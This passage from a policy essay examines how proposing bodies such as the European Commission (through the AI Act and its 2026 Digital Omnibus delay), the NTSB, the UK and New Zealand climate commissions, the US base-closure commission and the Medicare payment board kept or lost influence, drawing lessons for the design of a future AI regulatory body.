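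### The people who hold the right

Each of the 27 member states nominates one commissioner, and Parliament approves the Commission as a whole. The national leaders nominate the Commission's president, subject to election by Parliament. Commissioners serve five-year terms and may serve again.

Commissioners are well protected during their five-year terms. The treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, and a government cannot recall the commissioner it nominated. The president can make an individual commissioner resign, and the Court of Justice can remove one for serious misconduct. Parliament can remove only the whole Commission, which requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members of Parliament. In 1999 the Commission led by Jacques Santer resigned before Parliament could hold such a vote.

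Commissioners are much less protected at the end of a term. A commissioner who wants to stay needs the support of their home government, and a president who wants to stay needs the support of the national leaders and Parliament. All terms also end together, so the governments can replace the entire Commission at once instead of a few members at a time.

### Does the Commission keep proposing?

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Commission proposals stalled because national governments would not agree to them. Under the Luxembourg compromise of 1966, an informal understanding among the governments, a country could insist on consensus when it thought its vital interests were at stake. Recessions also made governments less willing to open their markets to one another. The Commission kept drafting laws. In 1970, for example, it proposed a legal form for companies that operate across Europe, but the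 Council did not adopt a revised version until 2001. The Commission could keep the idea alive, but it could not produce a rule while the governments were unwilling.

In 1985 the Commission published a programme of about 300 measures to complete the single market by the end of 1992, many of them based on earlier drafts. The great majority passed in time. But the national leaders had asked for the programme, and in the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, they allowed the Council to decide most of it by qualified majority, so the Commission no longer had to satisfy the least willing country on those measures. Its stock of drafts probably saved time once the governments were ready to act, and an AI body could usefully keep a similar stock for when alarm about AI next makes governments willing to pass rules.

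The record after 2014 is less encouraging. The Commission still had the exclusive right to propose laws, but it wanted to do less. Its work programme for 2015 contained 23 new initiatives, compared with an average of more than 130 a year in the previous five programmes. This fall of about 82 per cent overstates the reduction in laws, because one initiative may contain several. The programme also listed 80 pending proposals that the Commission intended to withdraw or change. The Commission's new president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had promised to concentrate on large problems and leave smaller ones to the member states.

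Counting proposals also reveals little about who had the idea. The Commission estimated in the 1990s that only about 5 to 10 per cent of its proposals were purely its own initiative. Most of the others updated existing laws, carried out international agreements or answered requests from governments, Parliament and interest groups. The Commission may therefore make many proposals because the approvers are still interested, not because it works without their encouragement. To judge whether a body can keep working when approvers lose interest, one would have to count the proposals that nobody powerful had requested.

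### The AI Act and the liability proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI before she became the Commission's president in 2019, and Parliament had formally requested it in October 2020. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk they pose, banned some uses and applied most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

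The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. The Council was a week from finishing its own draft when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. Parliament and the Council then added one, according to *AI Act* (2025) by EPRS, Parliament's research service. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Gabriele Mazzini, its principal drafter inside the Commission, later complained that alarm and time pressure do not produce solid laws.

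The approvers, not the Commission, gave the Act its rules on frontier models. They could do this quickly because they already had a proposal to amend. If they could only have accepted or rejected the 2021 text, they would have had to pass a law without these rules or wait for a new draft. A ban on amendments is risky in AI because the technology may change considerably between the proposal and the vote. A body whose proposals cannot be amended would at least need to be able to revise them itself late in the process.

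The Act also lets the Commission respond to some kinds of drift without a new law. *Implementing the AI Act*, from the Centre for European Reform, explains that the Commission can add uses to the high-risk category and change the rules on which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" and need stricter safeguards. The think tank worried that this would leave firms unsure which rules would apply to their products. The Commission can also take systems out of the stricter categories.

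In September 2022 the Commission made its second AI proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected to the withdrawal.

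Even when the Council challenged the withdrawal of the aid proposal, it accepted that the Commission could withdraw a draft after a long lack of progress. But the Commission withdrew the liability proposal after less than two and a half years, while Parliament was still working on it. It had waited much longer with the company statute, despite unwilling governments. Once the liability proposal was withdrawn, neither Parliament nor the Council could propose a replacement.

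### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It argued mainly that firms still lacked the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. The two European standards bodies responsible had missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying, "This is not about backing down from the rules." It also mentioned reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns.

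Parliament and the Council moved fast, reaching a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June (Pala, 2026). *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, Pala's report on the Council's vote, mentions concern among firms and member states that companies and regulators were not ready. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

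The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys by a year, to 2 August 2028. As Legal 500 explains in *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A company that launches a recruitment tool during the extra 16 months may therefore never have to meet the high-risk requirements for it.

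The Commission had wanted to loosen other requirements as well as the timetable. *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (PPC Land) and *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (The Brussels Times) report which safeguards lawmakers restored, and *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Mondaq, 2026) describes the compromise on staff training.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
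|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Once standards and guidance were ready, by December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready |
| Public registration of systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk category | Drop the duty | Keep the duty |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Drop the duty on companies | Companies must take measures to support it |
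| Use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Allow it more widely, under a looser test | Allow it more widely, but only where strictly necessary |
| AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

On these points the Parliament and the Council were stricter than the Commission, which had the exclusive right to propose the law. If the Commission had resisted, the Council would have needed unanimity to impose its changes. Instead, the European Commission welcomed the deal in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). It could not easily have threatened to withdraw the proposal. Restoring a registration duty did not defeat the purpose of the law, and withdrawal would have let the high-risk duties start in August, which the Commission wanted to avoid.

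The omnibus did not postpone most of the rules on general-purpose models. Providers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those that don't since August 2026. The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the omnibus as a broad pause. The omnibus therefore weakened the rules for frontier models less than the headlines suggested. But the Commission has moved slowly here too. By October 2026, according to EPRS, it had still not asked for formal standards for these models and was relying on a code of practice, which does not give firms the same legal assurance that they comply.

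### How the Commission prepares urgent proposals

The way an institution prepares laws matters more when nobody else can propose a rival draft. The Commission's own "Better Regulation" rules normally require it to consult the public and assess a proposal's likely effects. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined three sets of proposals for which the Commission had skipped these steps. They concerned farm policy, migrant smuggling and companies' duties to protect human rights and the environment. The last set was part of an earlier omnibus, Omnibus I. Her inquiry did not cover the Digital Omnibus.

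The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), issued six days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared earlier proposals. The Commission had claimed urgency on very different grounds without defining the term. For Omnibus I, it gave its own departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment, instead of the usual ten days or the 48 hours allowed in a fast-track procedure. Another of the proposals, on farming, became law within two months. The complainants, a group of civil society organisations, noted that the Commission published the supporting evidence for it seven months after that.

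The Commission replied that its rules were not legally binding and allowed exceptions in urgent cases. It said it had consulted interested groups and collected the relevant evidence before acting, and promised to record and explain future exceptions. The Ombudsman closed the cases on 23 June 2026, while the AI omnibus was awaiting the Council's final vote. In her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she welcomed these promises but found them too general. The Commission had listed "political context" among the possible reasons for urgency, and she worried that political priorities could become an excuse for rushing laws.

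She also found that the requests to skip the usual steps had come from the Commission's deputy secretary-general and its political leaders, not from the departments that wrote the proposals. The promise to record future requests seemed to cover only those from departments. The complainants added that the commissioner who decides on exemptions is also responsible for simplifying the EU's rules, so he may have to judge requests for his own proposals.

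The AI omnibus may not have had all the same faults. Still, the Jacques Delors Centre, in *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, thought that by the final stage of negotiations it was too late to assess the omnibus properly. The Commission moved quickly because the original deadline was less than nine months away when it made its proposal. But it had known by April 2025 that the standards were late, so it could have spent about seven months on an assessment before the proposal.

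A new AI body could avoid some of this with a rule that proposals to relax a safeguard need the same published evidence as proposals to tighten one. An exception for emergencies would be sensible, but the body's leaders should not be the only ones who decide what counts as an emergency.

### What the omnibus means for exclusive initiative

If the Commission had not proposed a delay, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would have begun in August 2026, whatever governments and companies wanted. In July 2025, after the heads of dozens of European companies called for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesman ruled one out. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

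This fits the setter model, in which an exclusive right to propose laws protects a rule only while the institution holding that right wants to keep the rule. The case does, however, refute the hope that such an institution will reliably defend its own earlier laws. Coffee's comparison of Europe with the United States after 2008 had encouraged that hope, but the Commission's attitudes on AI changed within five years, under the same president.

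The change may have been a reasonable correction. Without standards, firms would have had to guess what the law required, and many national authorities were not ready to enforce it. These are good reasons for some delay, but they do not explain why the Commission also wanted to drop the registration duty and the duty on staff knowledge, since companies could comply with both without new standards. Those changes fit better with its wider campaign to cut red tape.

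Weak insulation is a plausible explanation for the campaign. Von der Leyen warned in 2023 that AI might threaten humanity with extinction. In 2024, when Europe's slow growth had become a central political concern, she needed the national leaders and Parliament to give her a second term. According to the Centre for European Reform, she then told every commissioner to cut red tape. She may simply have changed her mind, as many others did after former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness that year. Outsiders cannot tell whether she changed her mind or was seeking reappointment, which is a reason to avoid renewable terms. The suspicion would be much weaker if she had been unable to seek a second term.

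Single terms alone would not have been enough, because a different president chosen by the same leaders in 2024 would probably have shared their priorities. Staggered terms would have kept some of the earlier commissioners in office, and a narrower mandate might have helped too. The Commission is responsible for growth, trade and industry as well as safety, so it has to balance them. A body responsible only for AI safety would have fewer reasons to give up a safeguard for competitiveness, though it would also be more likely to ignore the costs of its rules.

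It is also unclear whether a shared right of initiative would have produced a stricter law. Governments and firms wanted the delay, and the Parliament and the Council both passed it quickly. If either could have proposed it, they might have acted sooner. They might also have written a narrower law, since they rejected many of the Commission's other changes. The exclusive right probably protected the original timetable for a few months, then let the Commission write the first draft of the new one.

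### The complaint that the Commission proposes too much

Many critics have the opposite worry, that the EU passes too many laws. Silicon Continent argues that the EU's institutions legislate because they cannot do much else. The EU's budget is only about 1 per cent of its members' income, and it has no general power to tax. Ambitious officials therefore build their careers by getting laws passed, and Members of the European Parliament are glad to help. People who have negotiated a law in detail are then reluctant to admit that it was a mistake.

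*The EU Commission's Legislative Monopoly Must End*, written under the pen name Hedges, makes the same argument more forcefully. Hedges writes that a department with no new laws to propose risks looking redundant, and cites Draghi's report, which compares about 13,000 EU acts with about 3,000 in the United States. Hedges wants to move the right of initiative from the Commission to Parliament.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of the 13,000 acts were technical measures that never went through the full legislative procedure, and the American figure leaves out rules made by federal agencies and the states. The Centre for European Reform notes that American firms are more likely than European ones to report business regulation as a barrier to investment. But it agrees that Europe's technology laws overlap and contradict one another, and that this has probably contributed to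 poor investment in the sector.

The argument about careers is more persuasive, and it matters for the design of an AI body. Staff whose promotion depends on new proposals will keep making them after public interest fades, as the founders want, but they will also propose rules that nobody needs. An official can build a career on a simplification law as well as on a safety law, so the incentive does not favour strict rules. Hedges partly concedes this by complaining that the Commission produces more legislation even when it tries to cut it, citing the Digital Omnibus.

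It is not clear that the Commission's exclusive right explains the number of EU laws. The right reduces the number of institutions that can propose laws, and the fall in new initiatives after 2014 shows that the Commission can choose to propose fewer. Moving the right to Parliament would give it to politicians who, by Silicon Continent's own account, are just as eager to legislate. The exclusive right does make repeal harder, because a law's critics have to persuade the institution that proposed it.

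Silicon Continent claimed in the autumn of 2025 that the system had no mechanism to encourage self-correction. The Commission proposed the omnibus within weeks, so the claim was at least too strong. But Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that the Commission only postponed the hard decision about which duties are worth their cost. The new deadlines give the Commission until December 2027 to decide. Most of the present commissioners will still be in office when the duties begin, since their terms run until late 2029.

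## Accident investigators and climate advisers that recommend but cannot enforce

The European Commission could have kept the AI Act's original deadlines by not proposing a delay, but it proposed one, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it. Accident investigators and climate advisers have much less power, because governments can reject their recommendations and write rules without them. Even so, some have repeated the same unwelcome recommendation for decades.

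### The US National Transportation Safety Board

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to investigate accidents and recommend ways to prevent more. It began inside the Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulate aircraft, trains and road vehicles. Congress moved it out of the department in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, its investigators could not be objective while working there, because an accident may reveal failings in the transport system that the department regulates.

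The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The terms do not fully protect members, since President Trump dismissed one in 2025. The board also depends on agencies it may have to criticise. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that the board's limited budget forces it to work closely with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, when it investigates crashes.

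The board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to them in writing within 90 days. The reply must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of each recommendation, and give a timetable for whatever it accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes the recommendations and replies in a free database. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on unfinished and refused recommendations about airlines, and explain any missed deadlines. Manufacturers and other recipients outside the department have no duty to reply, but the board asks them to on its page *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*.

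The board decides whether each reply is acceptable and tracks the recommendation until closing it, which usually takes several years. By August 2026 it had issued more than 15,800 recommendations, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. Recipients had carried out 82 per cent of the roughly 13,000 closed by the end of 2025. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported almost the same rate when the total was 12,100.

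That success rate makes the board look more influential than it is. It leaves out open recommendations, including some that agencies have resisted for years. With those included, recipients have carried out about 68 per cent of all the board's recommendations. The rate also counts small and large changes equally. In April 2026 the board recorded a success when a manufacturer told mechanics to fit a new lock ring whenever they took apart a mechanism in a seaplane's tail. That was a useful change after a crash that killed ten people, but it was much easier than changing every airliner in the country.

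The annual report also shows how federal regulators responded.

| Agency | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Still open after an unacceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| US Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Whole department and Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

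An agency that must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation can still give weak ones. In 2025 the board gave up on three recommendations it had made to the FAA in 2019 about sightseeing and similar flights. One asked the FAA to define "aerial work", and another asked it to put all air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards. According to the board's summaries, the FAA answered all three by defending its interpretation of "aerial work". It also pointed to a new rule that made more operators set up safety management systems, but the board replied that this was no substitute for national standards. Anyone can read the exchange and judge the FAA's reasons, but the FAA still doesn't have to change anything.

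The numbers used earlier for the setter model give a rough idea of how much a duty to respond matters. Suppose an approver can write its own rule, wants a strictness of 30, and finds refusing a recommendation in public as unpleasant as a rule 5 points from its ideal. It will then accept a recommendation of up to 35. If a crash makes refusal as unpleasant as a rule 30 points away, it will accept up to 60. This is another reason for a body to keep proposals ready, as the Commission did before 1985.

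### Fifty years of train control

In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, after one failed to stop at a signal. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began recommending automatic train control the next year. The modern version, positive train control, stops a train that is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast. From 2001 it appeared in some form almost every year on the board's list of most wanted improvements, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*.

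Congress did not require railways to install positive train control until 2008, a few weeks after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. METRO Magazine reported that the first deadline, in 2015, slipped to 2018, and to 2020 for some railways. The NTSB (2021) announced that it would close its last three key recommendations after the railways met the final deadline. By then it had issued 82 recommendations on the subject and investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, which killed 305 people, according to the magazine Safety+Health. James Hall, a former chairman of the board, said at an event covered by Trains magazine that it took a "tombstone mentality" to get Congress to act.

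The board's persistence probably helped in 2008, because Congress had a long record of similar accidents and a well-known remedy when it finally wanted to act. But the board's critics had reason to object, since the accidents killed about six people a year and the railways spent billions of dollars on the system. The Federal Railroad Administration, which had to compare costs with benefits, estimated in 2010 that the system would cost roughly twenty times as much as the accidents it prevented. The board could keep recommending the system more easily because it did not have to make that comparison.

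### A regulator that must weigh costs

The FAA can make binding rules for airlines and manufacturers, and can fine or ground those that break them. For a major rule, it must normally show that the benefits justify the costs, so it may have good reasons to refuse a recommendation that would make flying safer. But it may also be too sympathetic to the industry, since the law required it to promote aviation until 1996.

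The two agencies have disagreed for years about equipment that helps pilots avoid collisions. Aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The board has recommended ADS-B In several times over the past two decades, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, but the FAA has never required it.

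On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA restricted helicopter flights in the area straight after, as its administrator, Bryan Bedford, later told the Senate. The NTSB made urgent recommendations about the helicopter routes that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. In January 2026 the board adopted a final report with 50 recommendations, listed in Homendy (2026), *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*. The board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards, and for failing to review its data and act on earlier recommendations to move them.

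Congress took much longer over ADS-B In, even after so many deaths. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to require it. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds that its fast-track procedure required. AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reports that opponents preferred a rival bill, whose sponsors said it addressed all 50 recommendations. Two days after the vote, the NTSB (2026) published a letter to Congress saying that the rival bill would leave out many of them, including the one on ADS-B In. Some House members also objected to the cost for airlines, according to AVweb's *NTSB*.

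Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, reports that Bedford said in July that the FAA could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. On 17 November the leaders of the House and Senate transport committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that already carry ADS-B Out. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, notes that they had not settled the rules for military aircraft. Congress still had to pass the law.

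The board had no vote, but both sides in Congress judged the bills by its recommendations, and it could contradict politicians who claimed to have followed them. An AI body that published specific recommendations could have similar influence. But whoever had to approve them might still take twenty years to act, which would be far too slow for AI.

### The UK Climate Change Committee

British climate policy avoids some of this delay by setting deadlines for the government's decisions. Only a handful of MPs opposed the Climate Change Act of 2008. It requires ministers to set a limit on national emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about twelve years in advance. The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts that must recommend the level of each budget. The committee has to consider the economy, competitiveness and energy supplies as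 well as the climate. Ministers who choose a different level must publish their reasons, and ministers must reply to the committee's yearly report on progress.

The deadline probably matters more than the duty to give reasons. If the FAA ignores a recommendation, the old rule stays in place. A British minister who rejects the committee's figure must still propose another and defend it in Parliament, so accepting the committee's is usually easier. Governments set each of the first six budgets, which run to 2037, at the recommended level, except that they left international shipping out of the fifth. In 2019 the committee recommended a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament approved it within two months.

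Governments have been less willing to follow the committee's advice on how to meet these targets. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emission cuts needed to meet the 2030 target. Successive governments have supported airport expansion despite its warnings. After environmental groups sued, the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful. The committee cannot enforce the budgets, but its public assessments help people who can take the government to court.

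The cross-party agreement behind the Act has since broken down. In 2023 the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. The committee's chair left that year, and an interim chair led it for about two years. Even so, the committee criticised Sunak's changes and, in February 2025, recommended a seventh budget that would cut emissions to 87 per cent below their 1990 level by 2040.

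In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act, arguing that it had added costs without reducing global emissions. Her party was in power when the government set the fourth, fifth and sixth budgets. Reform UK, which led the polls at the time, also opposed the net zero target. A future government could repeal the Act with an ordinary majority in Parliament, so the protection it gives the committee depends on who wins elections. Badenoch's supporters could reply that it should, because a budget set twelve years ahead binds governments that voters have not yet chosen.

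### New Zealand's Climate Change Commission

New Zealand copied much of the British system in 2019, with nearly unanimous support in Parliament. Its Climate Change Commission advises on emissions budgets, the plans for meeting them and the carbon market. In December 2022 a Labour cabinet rejected the commission's advice on the carbon market, partly over concerns about the cost of living. A group of lawyers took the government to court, and ministers agreed to reconsider. In July 2023 they adopted market settings much closer to the advice.

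A new coalition took office later that year. In 2024 the commission recommended cutting methane emissions, which in New Zealand come mostly from farm animals, by at least 35 to 47 per cent by 2050, compared with 24 to 47 per cent in the existing law. But the government had asked a separate panel of scientists how large a cut would prevent methane from causing any additional warming. In October 2025 the government chose a target of 14 to 24 per cent, in line with the panel's findings. The panel's science was legitimate, but the panel answered a narrower question than the commission, which had considered how much New Zealand should do. A government can avoid unwelcome advice by commissioning a second opinion, without having to show that the first was wrong.

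In November 2025 the government went further and announced that the commission would no longer advise on plans for meeting the budgets. It intended to keep the commission's advice on the budgets themselves and its progress reports. Ministers would no longer have to explain why a plan left out recommended policies, because a duty to respond applies only to advice the law lets a body give. The commission could still report later that the country was missing its targets, but by then it would be harder to catch up.

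### Why these bodies kept proposing

All of these bodies could make recommendations without waiting for a government to take an interest. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, so each new crash gives it another chance to repeat its advice. The British committee must recommend a new carbon budget every five years. The European Commission, by contrast, was free to propose far fewer new initiatives after 2014. The founders of an AI body could copy the NTSB and the British committee by requiring it to investigate every serious incident and to review each important threshold by a fixed date. The reviews would matter more than the investigations for dangers that cause few small accidents before a very large one.

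Having so little power may also have helped these bodies keep making proposals, because a government can ignore a recommendation more easily than it can abolish the body that made it. The committee's advice is harder to ignore because the Act makes the budgets legally binding, and Badenoch promised to repeal the Act. Governments do sometimes abolish advisers, however. Australia's government closed its Climate Commission in 2013, and the commissioners continued their work as the Climate Council, funded by private donations.

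Judging these bodies only by how often governments obeyed them would be misleading. The NTSB proposed train control for 38 years before Congress required it. The British committee got its carbon budgets accepted almost at once but could not get ministers to adopt adequate plans. Both did their job of proposing, and how governments responded depended mainly on accidents, deadlines and elections.

### Whether the proposing body should also enforce

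Regular inspections of companies show an enforcement body which rules fail in practice. A body that only proposes rules can get much of this information if it has a legal right to investigate. Title 49 lets the NTSB's investigators inspect records and do "anything necessary to conduct an investigation". An AI body could have similar access to models and incident records without the power to fine anyone.

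A respected investigator seems able to get results without threatening penalties, though companies may listen more carefully to a body that can punish them. The NTSB counted 356 safety improvements in 2025 that its work had prompted without a formal recommendation. For example, Boston's transit authority began to install cameras in all its streetcars after investigators explained that they could not tell why a driver had passed a red signal. The NTSB chose what to count, and some of these improvements might have happened anyway.

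The main argument for separating investigation from enforcement is that an enforcer may have to judge its own past decisions. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane with four bolts missing. The NTSB blamed Boeing and found that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed. If the FAA had led the investigation, it would have had to judge its own inspectors. The FAA also works closely with manufacturers and lets their employees do some certification work on its behalf, so a harsh finding could damage relationships it needs.

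In 1974, Congress made the NTSB fully independent and abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had promoted nuclear power while also deciding whether reactors were safe enough to operate, and critics thought the promotion had weakened its safety work. Congress gave research and development to one new agency and safety regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

This split separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The NRC still both writes safety rules and enforces them, so the split does not support separating proposal from enforcement, though people sometimes cite it for that purpose. The agency's habits took time to change, since many of its staff came from its predecessor. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a temporary presidential commission with no power over reactors reported publicly that the old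 promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work.

For AI, these cases support separating the body that proposes rules from the one that enforces them, and giving the proposing body a right to inspect both the enforcer's and the developers' records. The enforcer could weigh the costs of each proposal, but would have to accept the proposal or publish its analysis by a fixed date. The two bodies would have to compete for the few people who understand frontier models. Any such division has this drawback, including the British proposal to keep an AI regulator apart from the AI Security Institute. In a small country, the drawback might outweigh the benefits of separation. A single agency could then keep a separate investigation unit, with its own budget and the right to publish findings without the agency head's approval.

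## Bodies whose proposals are hard to amend or block, and industry-funded rule-writers

Governments can defeat an accident investigator's recommendation by doing nothing, but a few bodies make proposals that take effect unless somebody stops them in time. Other bodies rely on an industry's money and expertise, so they depend less on politicians staying interested.

### Closing military bases

Hardly any members of Congress will agree to close a military base in their own district, even if they think the United States has too many bases. A 1977 law made closures harder by requiring long studies, which opponents could challenge in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, the law effectively stopped the Defense Department from closing large domestic bases.

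In 1988 Congress let a temporary commission choose which military bases to close. The defense secretary picked its members, and the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* mentions complaints of partisanship in the selection of bases. A 1990 law had the president appoint the commissioners after consulting the leaders of Congress, and required the Senate to confirm them.

Each later round followed the same steps. The defense secretary proposed a list of bases to close or reorganise. The commission held hearings, visited bases and could change the list. The president either accepted the whole list or sent it back. Once he accepted it, Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list and could not remove individual bases. If Congress did nothing, the department had to begin the closures within two years and finish within six.

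Congress could reject a list only by joint resolution, which the president could veto. Since he had just approved the list, opponents would probably have needed two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. In the setter model, such a high threshold strongly favours the proposer. Pentz (2018, *BRAC overview*) counted the major closures in each round, and the table shows these counts next to the vote on rejecting each list.

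| Round | Major bases closed | Votes for and against rejecting the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | House, 43 to 381 |
| 1991 | 26 | House, 60 to 364 |
| 1993 | 28 | Senate, 12 to 83 |
| 1995 | 27 | House, 75 to 343 |
| 2005 | 24 | House, 85 to 324 |

Opponents never won much more than a fifth of the votes, so the threat of a veto did not decide the result. The ban on amendments probably mattered more. If Congress had voted on each base separately, members could have traded votes to save their own bases. With a single list, members whose bases were not on it had good reason to support it. An AI body that put its safeguards into one package might not get the same support, because most of its rules would burden the same few developers and none of them would feel spared.

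The first four rounds of base closures achieved most of what Congress wanted. Lockwood's *Military Base Closures* (2002) reported that the department finished work on all 451 installations on schedule, by the end of fiscal year 2001. *Military Base Closures*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the net savings at $28.9 billion through 2003 and about $7 billion a year after that. But it called these estimates imprecise because the armed services had not updated them regularly.

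However, Congress had to authorise each round of this procedure. After 1995, many Republicans accused President Clinton of interfering in the process to keep jobs at two large air bases, in California and Texas, before the 1996 election. Congress rejected his requests for more rounds and did not authorise another until 2001.

That round, in 2005, damaged the procedure's reputation. GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) reported that the cost of carrying it out rose from an estimated $21 billion to about $35 billion. Wilcox (2017), using GAO's figures, showed that the expected net benefit over 20 years fell from $35.7 billion to $9.9 billion. Earlier rounds had mostly closed surplus bases as the armed forces shrank after the Cold War. In 2005 the department was fighting two wars and used the round to reorganise its forces, so many of the changes were unlikely to save money. The department also combined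 several closures into single recommendations without showing the cost of each. A ban on amendments protects expensive mistakes along with good proposals, so an AI body whose proposals can't be amended should have to publish the cost of every item in a package.

The department asked for another round every year from 2013 to 2017, when it estimated that 19 per cent of its base capacity was surplus. Critics replied that it had measured the surplus against a Cold War baseline. Congress refused and banned new rounds in its yearly defence laws, and the department then stopped asking. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from one of its subcommittees, provides money for base-closure work but does not authorise a new round. So once a round had begun, the procedure worked well even if Congress was inattentive, but Congress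 could prevent the next round by doing nothing. An AI body would need a permanent mandate with fixed dates, like the British climate committee's.

### The Medicare payment board

Congress tried a permanent version of this procedure in 2010 for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The Affordable Care Act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board. The president would appoint its 15 full-time members to six-year terms, with the Senate's consent. If Medicare's spending per person grew faster than a target, the board had to propose savings. The health secretary would then make the cuts unless Congress passed a law that saved at least as much in another way. The Senate could waive that savings requirement only with the votes of three-fifths of all senators.

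The Act also gave the board $15 million a year from Medicare's trust funds, so the board did not have to ask Congress for a budget. But Congress took back much of this money in later spending laws.

The board never had any members. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) explains that presidents had not nominated any because Medicare spending had never grown fast enough to trigger the cuts. In the official figures for 2015 to 2019, some of which were forecasts, spending per person grew an average of about 2.2 per cent a year, against a target of about 2.9 per cent. Earlier forecasts had put the trigger in 2017, but the new ones moved it to 2021.

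If cuts had been triggered while the board's seats were empty, the health secretary would have had to write the proposals. This would have given a politician the power that Congress meant for independent experts. That possibility worried some of the board's former supporters after the change of government in 2017. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, introduced a repeal bill titled the "Protecting Medicare from Executive Action Act".

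The board was also easy to weaken without repealing the law. The special procedures for handling its proposals in Congress counted as rules of each chamber, which a chamber can change alone. The House suspended those procedures by simple resolution at the start of its sessions in 2013, 2015 and 2017. The cuts could still have taken effect automatically, but the House was no longer bound by much of the procedure meant to limit how it could respond.

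The law turned health-care providers against the board and gave it few supporters. The board could not raise premiums, reduce benefits or ration care, so most of its savings would have had to come from payments to providers and private insurance plans. Most hospitals were exempt through 2019, according to the American Hospital Association's *House votes to repeal Independent Payment Advisory Board*, so other providers would have borne more of the cuts. The National Association for Home Care & Hospice, quoted in Eli's Hospice Insider, said that repeal had been a priority since the board's creation.

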